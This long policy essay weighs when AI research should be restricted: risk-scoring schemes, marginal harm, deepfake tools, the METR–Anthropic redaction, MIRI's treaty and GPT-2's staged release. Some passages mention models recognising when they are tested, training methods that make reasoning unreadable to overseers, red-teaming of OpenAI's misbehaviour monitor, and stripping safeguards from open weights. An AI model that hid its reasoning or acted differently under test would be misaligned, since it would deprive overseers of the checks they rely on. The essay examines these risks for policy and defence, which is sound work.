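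Security specialists have largely lost faith in DREAD. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* points out that raters disagree about what separates a 6 from a 7, which matters if a team fixes everything above 6.5. Discoverability can also jump from 1 to 10 overnight if someone posts the flaw online, which raises the average by 1.8 points and puts a 5.5 well above that threshold. Microsoft's own scores repeatedly conflicted with its rankings of flaws that outsiders had found, and the company switched to a different system. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) adds that DREAD ignores context, such as the software's environment.

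DREAD has two more problems as a guide to publication. Publishing a result makes it easy to find, so the discoverability score depends on the decision the reviewer is trying to make. Averaging the scores lets trivial features outweigh grave ones. A catastrophic attack with 10 for damage and 2 for everything else scores 3.6, while a harmless prank with 1 for damage and 9 for everything else scores 7.4.

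### Marginal harm and the choice of baseline

Neither approach forces the reviewer to compare the release with what attackers already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make that comparison central. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and the paper asks about the marginal harm of publishing their weights, meaning the harm beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. It sets out six steps:

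1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study can't show on its own that open models make society less safe, though the researchers stress that it isn't necessarily wrong.

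They then worked through two cases. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal harm of open models to be low, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence of criminals succeeding with open models. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the marginal harm to be considerable. Users can fine-tune an open model (train it a little further) to depict a particular person. People with no expertise can then use it, and some of these models run on a phone.

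The answer on security flaws quickly became outdated. It depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, but models now find serious flaws in real software. A finding of low marginal harm therefore needs an expiry date. This doesn't discredit the method, since step six stated the assumption where anyone could check it.

| Question | Shevlane and Dafoe | Hagendorff | DREAD | Kapoor and colleagues |
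|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Amplifies the result | Magnitude | Damage, affected users | No separate step |
| Specificity to harm | No separate factor | No separate parameter | No | No separate step |
| Skill and resources needed | Absorption and application | Skills, access | Exploitability, reproducibility | Part of naming the threat |
| Availability elsewhere | Counterfactual possession | Partly, under access | Only loosely, as discoverability | Central |
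| Help to defenders | Central | Partly, under awareness | No | Steps 3 and 5 |
| Reversibility | No separate factor | An additional question | No | A property of open weights, not a step |

None of the four lists specificity separately, although narrow limits depend on it more than on anything else. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework can't settle a release decision, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

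Discussions of open models have since usually focused on marginal harm, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records a broad consensus in favour of this approach. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared a deliberately misused version of gpt-oss with existing open and closed models, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

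Most criticism since then has been about the baseline, the situation the reviewer compares the release with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists developers' baselines as human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. The choice of baseline can lead to very different conclusions. If each new model is slightly more useful to criminals than the last, every model adds almost no danger compared with its predecessor, but the tenth might add a great deal compared with the world before any of them. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each release could look safe in this way while the total danger becomes unacceptable, and recommends that developers disclose which kind of baseline they use.

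Competitors' models are an especially awkward baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines company policies that allow weaker safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker protection. A company can easily misjudge its rival's model, and one careless release could lead several companies to weaken their safeguards. Releasing model weights makes the problem worse because nobody can withdraw them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to justify each open release by comparing it with the previous one.

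One partial remedy, proposed in the 2025 international report, is for developers or regulators to set a tolerable level of total risk first and then measure additions against it. Another, recommended in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is to state increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Even with these rules, it is hard to estimate what a release will do in the world, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges.

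The most detailed recent scheme comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide possible users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A reviewer should therefore ask what the most capable person willing to share a modified model could do.

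Tse and colleagues call for the heaviest scrutiny of open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for models that match them, and lighter checks for models well below them. This again measures danger against a moving frontier, so a model could qualify for light checks today with abilities that would have led the field two years ago. They partly address this problem by telling developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They also allow for society's ability to cope, so the same model could be acceptable once defences have improved.

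### A worked example with invented figures

The invented figures below show how the six questions might combine into a decision. They use the usual definition of risk as expected harm, which is the likelihood of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on AI risk regulation, also adopts this definition.

The harm that a restriction avoids is *e*(1 − *a*)*pL*, where *e* is the share of the artefact's spread that the restriction stops, *a* is the chance that attackers get the same result anyway, *p* is the chance of serious misuse, and *L* is the loss if that misuse happens. The reviewer compares this with the scientific and defensive value that society loses because of the restriction.

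| | Specific attack tool | General method | General method, extreme loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*, spread stopped | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *a*, attackers get it anyway | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *p*, chance of serious misuse | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *L*, loss | $500 million | $500 million | $1 trillion |
| Harm avoided | $32 million | $0.25 million | $500 million |
| Cost of restriction | $5 million | $50 million | $50 million |
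| Decision | Restrict | Publish | Restrict |

For the attack tool, the expected harm avoided is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $32 million, against a cost of $5 million. Even if the chance of misuse were 2% instead of 10%, the restriction would avoid $6.4 million of expected harm, which is still more than it costs.

The answer is more sensitive to *a*. Suppose a rival group is about to publish the same tool, so the reviewer raises *a* to 0.9. The harm avoided falls to $4 million and the answer becomes "publish". The rival can make the same calculation, and then both groups publish. Shevlane and Dafoe advise leaving other researchers' publications out of the estimate, which prevents this. The same advice applies to the baseline problem, because every earlier release raises *a* for the next one.

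With a loss of $500 million, the case for publishing the general method is even stronger. Even if the restriction worked perfectly and attackers had no other source, it would avoid only $5 million of harm, a tenth of its cost. This is why limits should be narrow. A general method has many uses that a restriction would block and a low chance of serious misuse, so restricting it rarely prevents enough harm to justify the cost.

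Extreme losses are a serious objection to the position because a possible loss of $1 trillion reverses the answer. But the reversal depends on keeping *p* at 1%. At 0.1% the harm avoided equals the cost, and at 0.01% it is only $5 million, so publication is clearly better. Nobody can reliably tell those probabilities apart for a kind of disaster that has never happened. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts its estimates from historical frequencies and incident reports, which experts then review. This approach works much better for bank fraud than for unprecedented catastrophes.

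The formula has no symbol for reversibility. In a close case, the permanence of publication favours a short wait.

### Face-swapping code

Face-swapping programs, which put one person's face onto another person in a video, are useful for film-making and satire, but people also use them to make fake pornography. One of the first controversial projects on GitHub was a face-swapping tool called deepfakes_faceswap. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), GitHub left it up but swiftly removed other, more plainly abusive models. GitHub was in effect applying the test of specificity.

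*DeepFaceLab* (2020) defends the release of another face-swapping program as a way to provide entertainment, make people more aware of manipulated video, and supply high-quality fakes to researchers who build detectors. Helping those researchers is a real defensive benefit, but it is smaller than it looks. A detector can protect a voter from a forged speech, but it does much less for someone whose face appears in a pornographic video, because the video humiliates them even if every viewer knows it is fake.

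Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed developers of open-source deepfake software about their responsibility for its use. Ehmke, who writes about technologists' ethics, lists four arguments the developers used to deny responsibility. They appealed to openness and to "Freedom Zero", the free-software principle that people may run a program for any purpose, and they argued that technology is just a tool, like a hammer, and that its spread is inevitable. The hammer argument is reasonable for a general face-swapper but much weaker for a program built to undress people in images. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the inevitability argument.

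Careful reviewers could disagree about whether face-swapping code should have been restricted. One could oppose restriction because the code has many lawful uses and crude versions were already circulating. Another could support it because the sexual abuse was common, required little skill and left victims without a good defence. The two might agree on every fact and still weigh the lawful uses differently.

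Withholding older code would now achieve little. Kapoor and colleagues consider it infeasible to keep image models away from abusers, but think crackdowns on models tailored to sexual abuse are feasible and justified. New research can still add to the harm by making fakes more convincing. *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026), for example, proposes a technique to remove the over-smoothed skin that often gives a fake away. The paper acknowledges that this is a dual-use problem and calls for consent, watermarks and a licence that forbids malicious use, which guide honest users but leave a blackmailer free to ignore the licence.

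Reviewers agree much more about "nudifiers", which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The developers of an early one, DeepNude, stopped selling it soon after its release, but Hagendorff found that people could still use it on various websites. Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'* reports British plans to outlaw making and distributing such tools. The phrase "no reason to exist" comes from the head of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that fights child sexual abuse imagery, and is a plain statement of the specificity test.

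The European Union's ban on nudifiers took effect on 2 December 2026. Its supporters describe its target in different ways. In *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026), a Luxembourg regulator says the rule concerns a system's intended purpose and use, "not the technology itself". In *Sexual Deepfakes* (Entrevue, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the ban's architects in the European Parliament, says the aim was to tackle the technology and ban it.

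The difference matters for general-purpose tools. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports the law firm Taylor Wessing's view that the ban can cover ordinary image generators if users can predictably get such pictures from them without significant technical changes and the safeguards are inadequate. This product rule would also make a good test for publishing model weights if the reviewer asked what people could get from the model after removing its safeguards, since anyone can alter published weights.

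### Computer vision used for surveillance

Computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, is much harder to judge. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) analyses more than 40,000 research papers and patents from three decades. Most of those examined closely describe technology for extracting data about people, usually about their bodies. More than 11,000 surveillance patents draw on computer-vision research, and the number of papers used in such patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

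That is strong evidence of a path from research to surveillance, but it doesn't show that the research is specific to surveillance or that every system described in a patent went into use. *Conservation tools* notes that the same methods, which biologists use to monitor wildlife, also let people unlock phones with their faces and help cars drive themselves. Withholding the general methods would mean losing major benefits, and many governments could develop or buy replacements.

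The deeper disagreement is over what counts as misuse, and more data about the technology won't resolve it. Police use camera footage to prevent and investigate crime, and *Exploring the surveillance technology discourse* treats that purpose as legitimate. Other people regard mass surveillance as a grave harm even where it is legal. One reviewer might set *p* close to 1 because governments already track people with these tools, while another might set it close to 0 because they see that tracking as lawful policing.

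They might still agree about particular artefacts. In 2018 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang published a study that used neural networks to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. It drew heavy criticism, though Hagendorff notes that John Leuner later replicated the findings. Kosinski and Wang argued that publication would let people protect themselves and let lawmakers act. But people can't change their faces, and a government that persecutes gay people won't pass a law to protect them. Leuner kept the source of the replication's data secret to reduce the threat. A reviewer could also withhold the trained model without restricting general research on image recognition.

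## When the potential for accident is clear

AI research has potential for accident if people could unintentionally cause harm by using its results. For example, a hospital might harm patients by using a published program that calculates drug doses but contains an error its developers missed.

The six questions about misuse aren't enough to decide a case like this. Severity and reversibility matter as much as before, but there is no attacker whose plans and alternatives a reviewer could estimate. Specificity doesn't help either, because the program's only purpose is a good one. The question about skill can even mislead a reviewer. A tool that only experts can operate is less useful to criminals, but the people who could cause the worst AI accidents are experts with a great deal of computing power.

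The careless user may therefore be a competent laboratory. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents earlier in 2026 that involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in its *Updates* that its president gave the US Senate written testimony about that incident in September.

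A detailed account of a dosing error mostly helps hospitals avoid it, whereas one of a security flaw may help a criminal. For many accident risks, the best response is therefore to publish more, unless someone could also exploit the underlying flaw on purpose.

### Artefacts that are unsafe to run

The simplest case is an artefact that does damage when someone runs it as intended, such as the dosing program or Crootof's trading algorithm. Its developers can often find the danger by testing it before publication. If an agent tested under conditions like those its users will face repeatedly deletes files it was told to keep, the danger is clear. The developers can then publish the paper and the test results, and withhold the working tool until they have fixed it.

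Such tests can make a danger clear, but passing them doesn't establish that a model is safe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Under the narrow-limits position, models that pass their tests are released, and some will turn out to be unsafe.

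Limits on publication also do not prevent accidents inside the laboratory, because a company can lose control of an agent it never publishes. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, which makes testing just before release an inadequate safeguard.

### Methods that make systems harder to oversee

Some methods are harmless in themselves but weaken the checks that developers use on their systems. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. A new training method could make models cheaper to run but leave that reasoning unreadable. METR regards legible and faithful reasoning as valuable for developing powerful AI safely, so widespread use of such a method would remove a useful safeguard.

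A reviewer could test before publication whether the method has this effect by training two small models, one with the method and one without, and comparing how often human readers catch their mistakes. The reviewer can't determine how much harm will follow, because that depends on how many developers adopt the method and how powerful their systems are by then. The effect would hardly matter in a small translation model.

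The danger of an accident is clearest when a method reliably defeats a check that developers depend on and saves them enough money that they will want to use it anyway. Even then, publishing the method with measurements of how much it weakens oversight may be better than withholding it, since another laboratory could discover that the method saves money and never check how it affects oversight.

Research that exposes weaknesses in oversight is different because its purpose is to repair them. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehaviour and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI needs the details, while everyone else mainly needs to know that the vulnerabilities exist and whether OpenAI has fixed them.

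### Results that speed up AI development

A more efficient way to train models could raise the risk of an accident by helping every developer build more capable systems sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. The method itself is neither unsafe to run nor hard to oversee. The gain in efficiency can be clear before publication, because the researchers will have measured it. But predicting an accident requires judgments about the whole field, since several laboratories would have to use the result, safety work would have to fall behind, and something would have to go seriously wrong.

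Anthropic acted on this worry when it redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026. It had given METR access to internal data and staff between 12 August and 29 October to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

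METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty.

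Readers can examine the benchmark trend themselves, but they have to take much of the explanation on trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages of ideas, data or computing power that might slow progress. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and wasn't confident. The redacted analysis matters a great deal to anyone trying to forecast the danger, and presumably also to a rival trying to speed up.

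Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the information was commercially sensitive and that releasing it risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong commercial reason to redact, and outsiders can't tell whether the safety reason would have been enough on its own. Marking each redaction as commercial or safety-related would at least show how much was withheld for each reason.

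Secrecy harmed safety here too. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". People who had only that report would have underestimated how fast AI development was moving. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

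The public learned more under this arrangement than it does under ordinary company secrecy. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

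On a strict reading, the narrow-limits position doesn't justify these redactions as a safety measure. Nobody could directly cause an accident with a chart of where Anthropic's progress came from, and the harm depends on a long chain of other people's decisions. Someone who thinks fast development is itself the accident would disagree. If that person is right, the problem with the narrow-limits position extends well beyond one report, because reviewing artefacts one at a time can't address a danger that thousands of papers each increase slightly.

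### A treaty that would restrict research by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has drafted an international treaty based on that view. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until people know how to do it safely, which they say could take decades. They think developers are not on track to make such AI safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans on all tasks.

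A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce limits on the computation used to train a model. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they believe, for three reasons, that limits on computation would fail without them.

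- Algorithms improve steadily. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and training it would no longer require approval. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers might be enough, and the treaty's designers don't want governments to monitor those.
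- Some improvements arrive suddenly. One estimate credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years of normal progress at once. Inspectors might get little warning of the next one.
- An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation than current methods, which would make the limits useless.

The draft treaty's *Article VIII* turns this reasoning into five categories of restricted research:

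1. improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
2. distributed or decentralised training, and training methods designed for widely available hardware
3. research into approaches to AI other than machine learning
4. advances in manufacturing AI chips
5. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

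A research division within the treaty's technical secretariat would classify all such work as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not share it or help with it in any way, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. The division could also revise the boundary between the two categories as conditions changed.

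This is much broader than anything biologists adopted. Fink's committee listed dangerous outcomes, while the third category covers a whole subject regardless of the findings. The first category would include work that only makes existing models cheaper to run. Scher and colleagues say they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars, but they concede that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". How broad they are in practice would depend on how much work the division banned and how much it only monitored, which the text does not specify.

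One study in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers finds that spreading training across many linked sites could undermine rules based on computing power, and recommends countermeasures such as tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers. A regulator who banned the entire second category would lose studies like this, which governments need to write workable rules.

The treaty's supporters argue against waiting until the danger is clear. They say nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so by the time there is evidence, the model may already exist and its weights may have spread. Governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more intrusive. According to MIRI's summary, another paper makes the same argument about delay in general, listing better algorithms and the release of dangerous models among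 the developments that could make effective limits unachievable.

This is the strongest challenge to narrow limits, and its strength depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is around 10%, almost any setback to science is worth accepting, as the worked calculation with an extreme loss suggested. If it is a thousand times smaller, decades of lost medical and scientific progress could easily outweigh the benefit. We can't determine the chance from the survey figures, because they record what researchers believe.

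Broad restrictions also work only if nearly everyone cooperates. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to agree to a halt. A single university or journal that adopted their categories would give up a lot of research and slow the field very little. Their argument supports a treaty much better than it supports broad restrictions without one.

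### Checking compliance with a research ban

A ban on AI research would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because an idea for a better algorithm can stay in someone's head. Scher asks how rival governments could check that nobody was doing banned research, but leaves open which research to ban. The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight would help find secret projects, 12 would apply to organisations that declare themselves to inspectors, five would check how people use known AI chips, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

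Two of them would make the treaty part of routine scientific work. Laboratories doing controlled research would register their plans before starting, and inspectors would review their results before publication. Software could do most of the sorting to avoid long delays. But Scher admits that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult. Narrow review has the same problem, but here it would affect many more papers.

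Enforcement is easier than it sounds, for several reasons. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious developers eventually need a lot of hardware, which is easier to find. Making the research a crime would also deter most people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

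Other factors make restrictions harder to enforce. Small early experiments are very difficult to detect, and Scher considers secret data centres the most serious problem. AI systems may soon do most AI research, and they are easier to copy and harder to find than human experts. But people would have fewer moral and legal objections to close surveillance of software than of scientists.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. One model for encouraging whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which since 2010 has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported financial wrongdoing. For declared laboratories, Scher prefers automated review of their code, with a human inspector brought in only when something looked wrong. Nuclear power is a more intrusive precedent, with full-time government inspectors at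 every American plant since 1978.

The list also includes lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these mechanisms to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do similar damage by accident. The paper does not settle how easy verification would be. To enforce narrow limits, a reviewer needs to see only the few artefacts in question and does not have to prove that a whole country has stopped researching a subject.

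### A model in which open findings slow the race

Anthropic and MIRI both assume that sharing research speeds up AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes conditions under which sharing would slow it down.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three competing laboratories during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

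Delay makes catastrophe less likely because safety research has longer to accumulate. Gan calls the reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*. Laboratories slow down until *V* falls to a certain hurdle, and the hurdle depends on who is deciding. If one rule binds all the laboratories, they accept another month whenever *V* is at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A laboratory racing on its own accepts it only if

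*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* is how strongly an early finish affects the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is larger than *r* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second is the reward for getting ahead of rivals.

Gan sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. The racing hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

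| | Racing | Separate laboratories, prize awarded by lottery | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for one more month of delay | 8.3% | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 50% | 0.33% | 0.06% |
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 55 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 12% | 6% |

Now suppose every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, so the reward for racing disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances all of them together, so each has to weigh all the danger its work adds. The hurdle drops to *r*, and the laboratories slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing that rule.

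This is a serious challenge to secrecy on safety grounds, because secrecy that protects a laboratory's lead also gives the laboratory a reason to race. But the numbers are only illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing laboratories would spend exactly half their computing power on research. The contest therefore matters largely because of how the example was set up. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or its probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes laboratories spend that much on research.

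The model also leaves out the effect that worries Anthropic, which is that sharing could speed up research. In the model, three laboratories that pool their findings advance no faster than one laboratory working alone and using the same share of its computing power. In practice, they would avoid repeating each other's work and could combine their best ideas. Sharing would weaken the motive to race but make each hour of research more productive, and the model can't show which effect would be larger. It also leaves out criminals, since the only danger it includes is AI that escapes control or fails catastrophically.

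It also does not show what happens if one laboratory publishes while its rivals keep their work private, which is the choice Anthropic faced in November. Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of the ideal: they come late, laboratories withhold some of their research, and the findings also reach foreign competitors. Sharing only among domestic laboratories would therefore also require limiting foreign access.

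## Withholding a part: delay, redaction and access for vetted users

Most restrictions that AI researchers have tried hold back part of a project, from some people, for some length of time. They fall between MIRI's treaty, which would ban whole lines of research, and one version of Gan's model, in which laboratories publish every finding immediately.

A reviewer who finds a clear danger still has to decide how much to restrict. Under the reasoning for narrow limits, the restriction should be the smallest one that removes the danger. The options differ in content, distribution and timing, the three respects that Whittlestone and Ovadya identified.

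| Form | What is withheld | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The whole result | Everyone except those who can fix the problem | Until a fix is ready or a set date |
| Staged release | The more capable versions | The public, though partners may get them early | Until the next stage |
| Redaction | Details that would let a reader repeat the work | All readers | Indefinitely, unless the authors restore them |
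| Managed access | Sensitive data, code or tools | Anyone who has not passed vetting | Until the risk subsides |
| Altering the artefact | A dangerous ability | Everyone, including honest users | As long as nobody puts it back |

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was worried about people using large language models to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation and phishing emails. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

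OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the restriction to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

When OpenAI announced the model in February, it promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its stance in May and began to call the approach a "staged release". By then it had published a version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, nine months after the announcement.

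Four research institutions studied the larger versions before the public could use them. OpenAI gave them either the model itself, under a non-commercial agreement, or a secure way to generate text with it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recall in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that these agreements took extensive negotiation.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Most of these groups were cautious too, and nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2. The two Brown students soon released their own version of that size, and by the time OpenAI published the full model in November, larger ones were already available. OpenAI had kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a complete test case.

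Solaiman and colleagues also looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The people discussing it mostly had little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to the media attention that followed the announcement, so the warning seems to have drawn some of the interest it was meant to guard against. They could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

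OpenAI's partners tested how GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small last increase as a reason to release the full model.

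Generated text turned out to be difficult to detect. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine articles would flag 50,000 in every million.

The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm. People may have used the time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been good enough to attract competent criminals. The second explanation seems more likely, because the 774-million-parameter version was almost as convincing as the full model, and no evidence of its misuse had appeared after three months in public. Solaiman and colleagues also found that getting consistently convincing messages out of GPT-2 still took a lot of human supervision.

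In 2019, some people thought the decision was a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The fear now looks exaggerated for that model, since anyone can download models with nearly 2,000 times as many parameters. The practice of releasing models in stages has held up better, and leading companies now follow it routinely. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, and recommends that outside auditors examine models during staged releases.

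A delay is useful only if someone uses the time. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other organisations working on AI, hosted a dinner where guests played the review panel of an imaginary company. One of the main considerations, as Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, was that one organisation can seldom prevent a result from appearing but may delay it by a few months or years. The panel should therefore ask how long a defence would take to build, and whether a few central actors could put it in place if they had advance notice. For GPT-2's fake text, there was nobody to notify who could fix the problem.

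Staged release also fails if the withheld material leaks. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days. That left little time for serious research into the model's social effects, which usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

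Withholding the full version of GPT-2 was also a weak restriction because OpenAI had published the method and a small working model. The main remaining obstacle to replication was the cost of training. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could replicate the results even if OpenAI never released the full version.

### Redaction: the protein-design paper

A redacted paper reports a finding but leaves out details that would help someone misuse it. In 2013, for example, researchers reported a suspected new botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic information.

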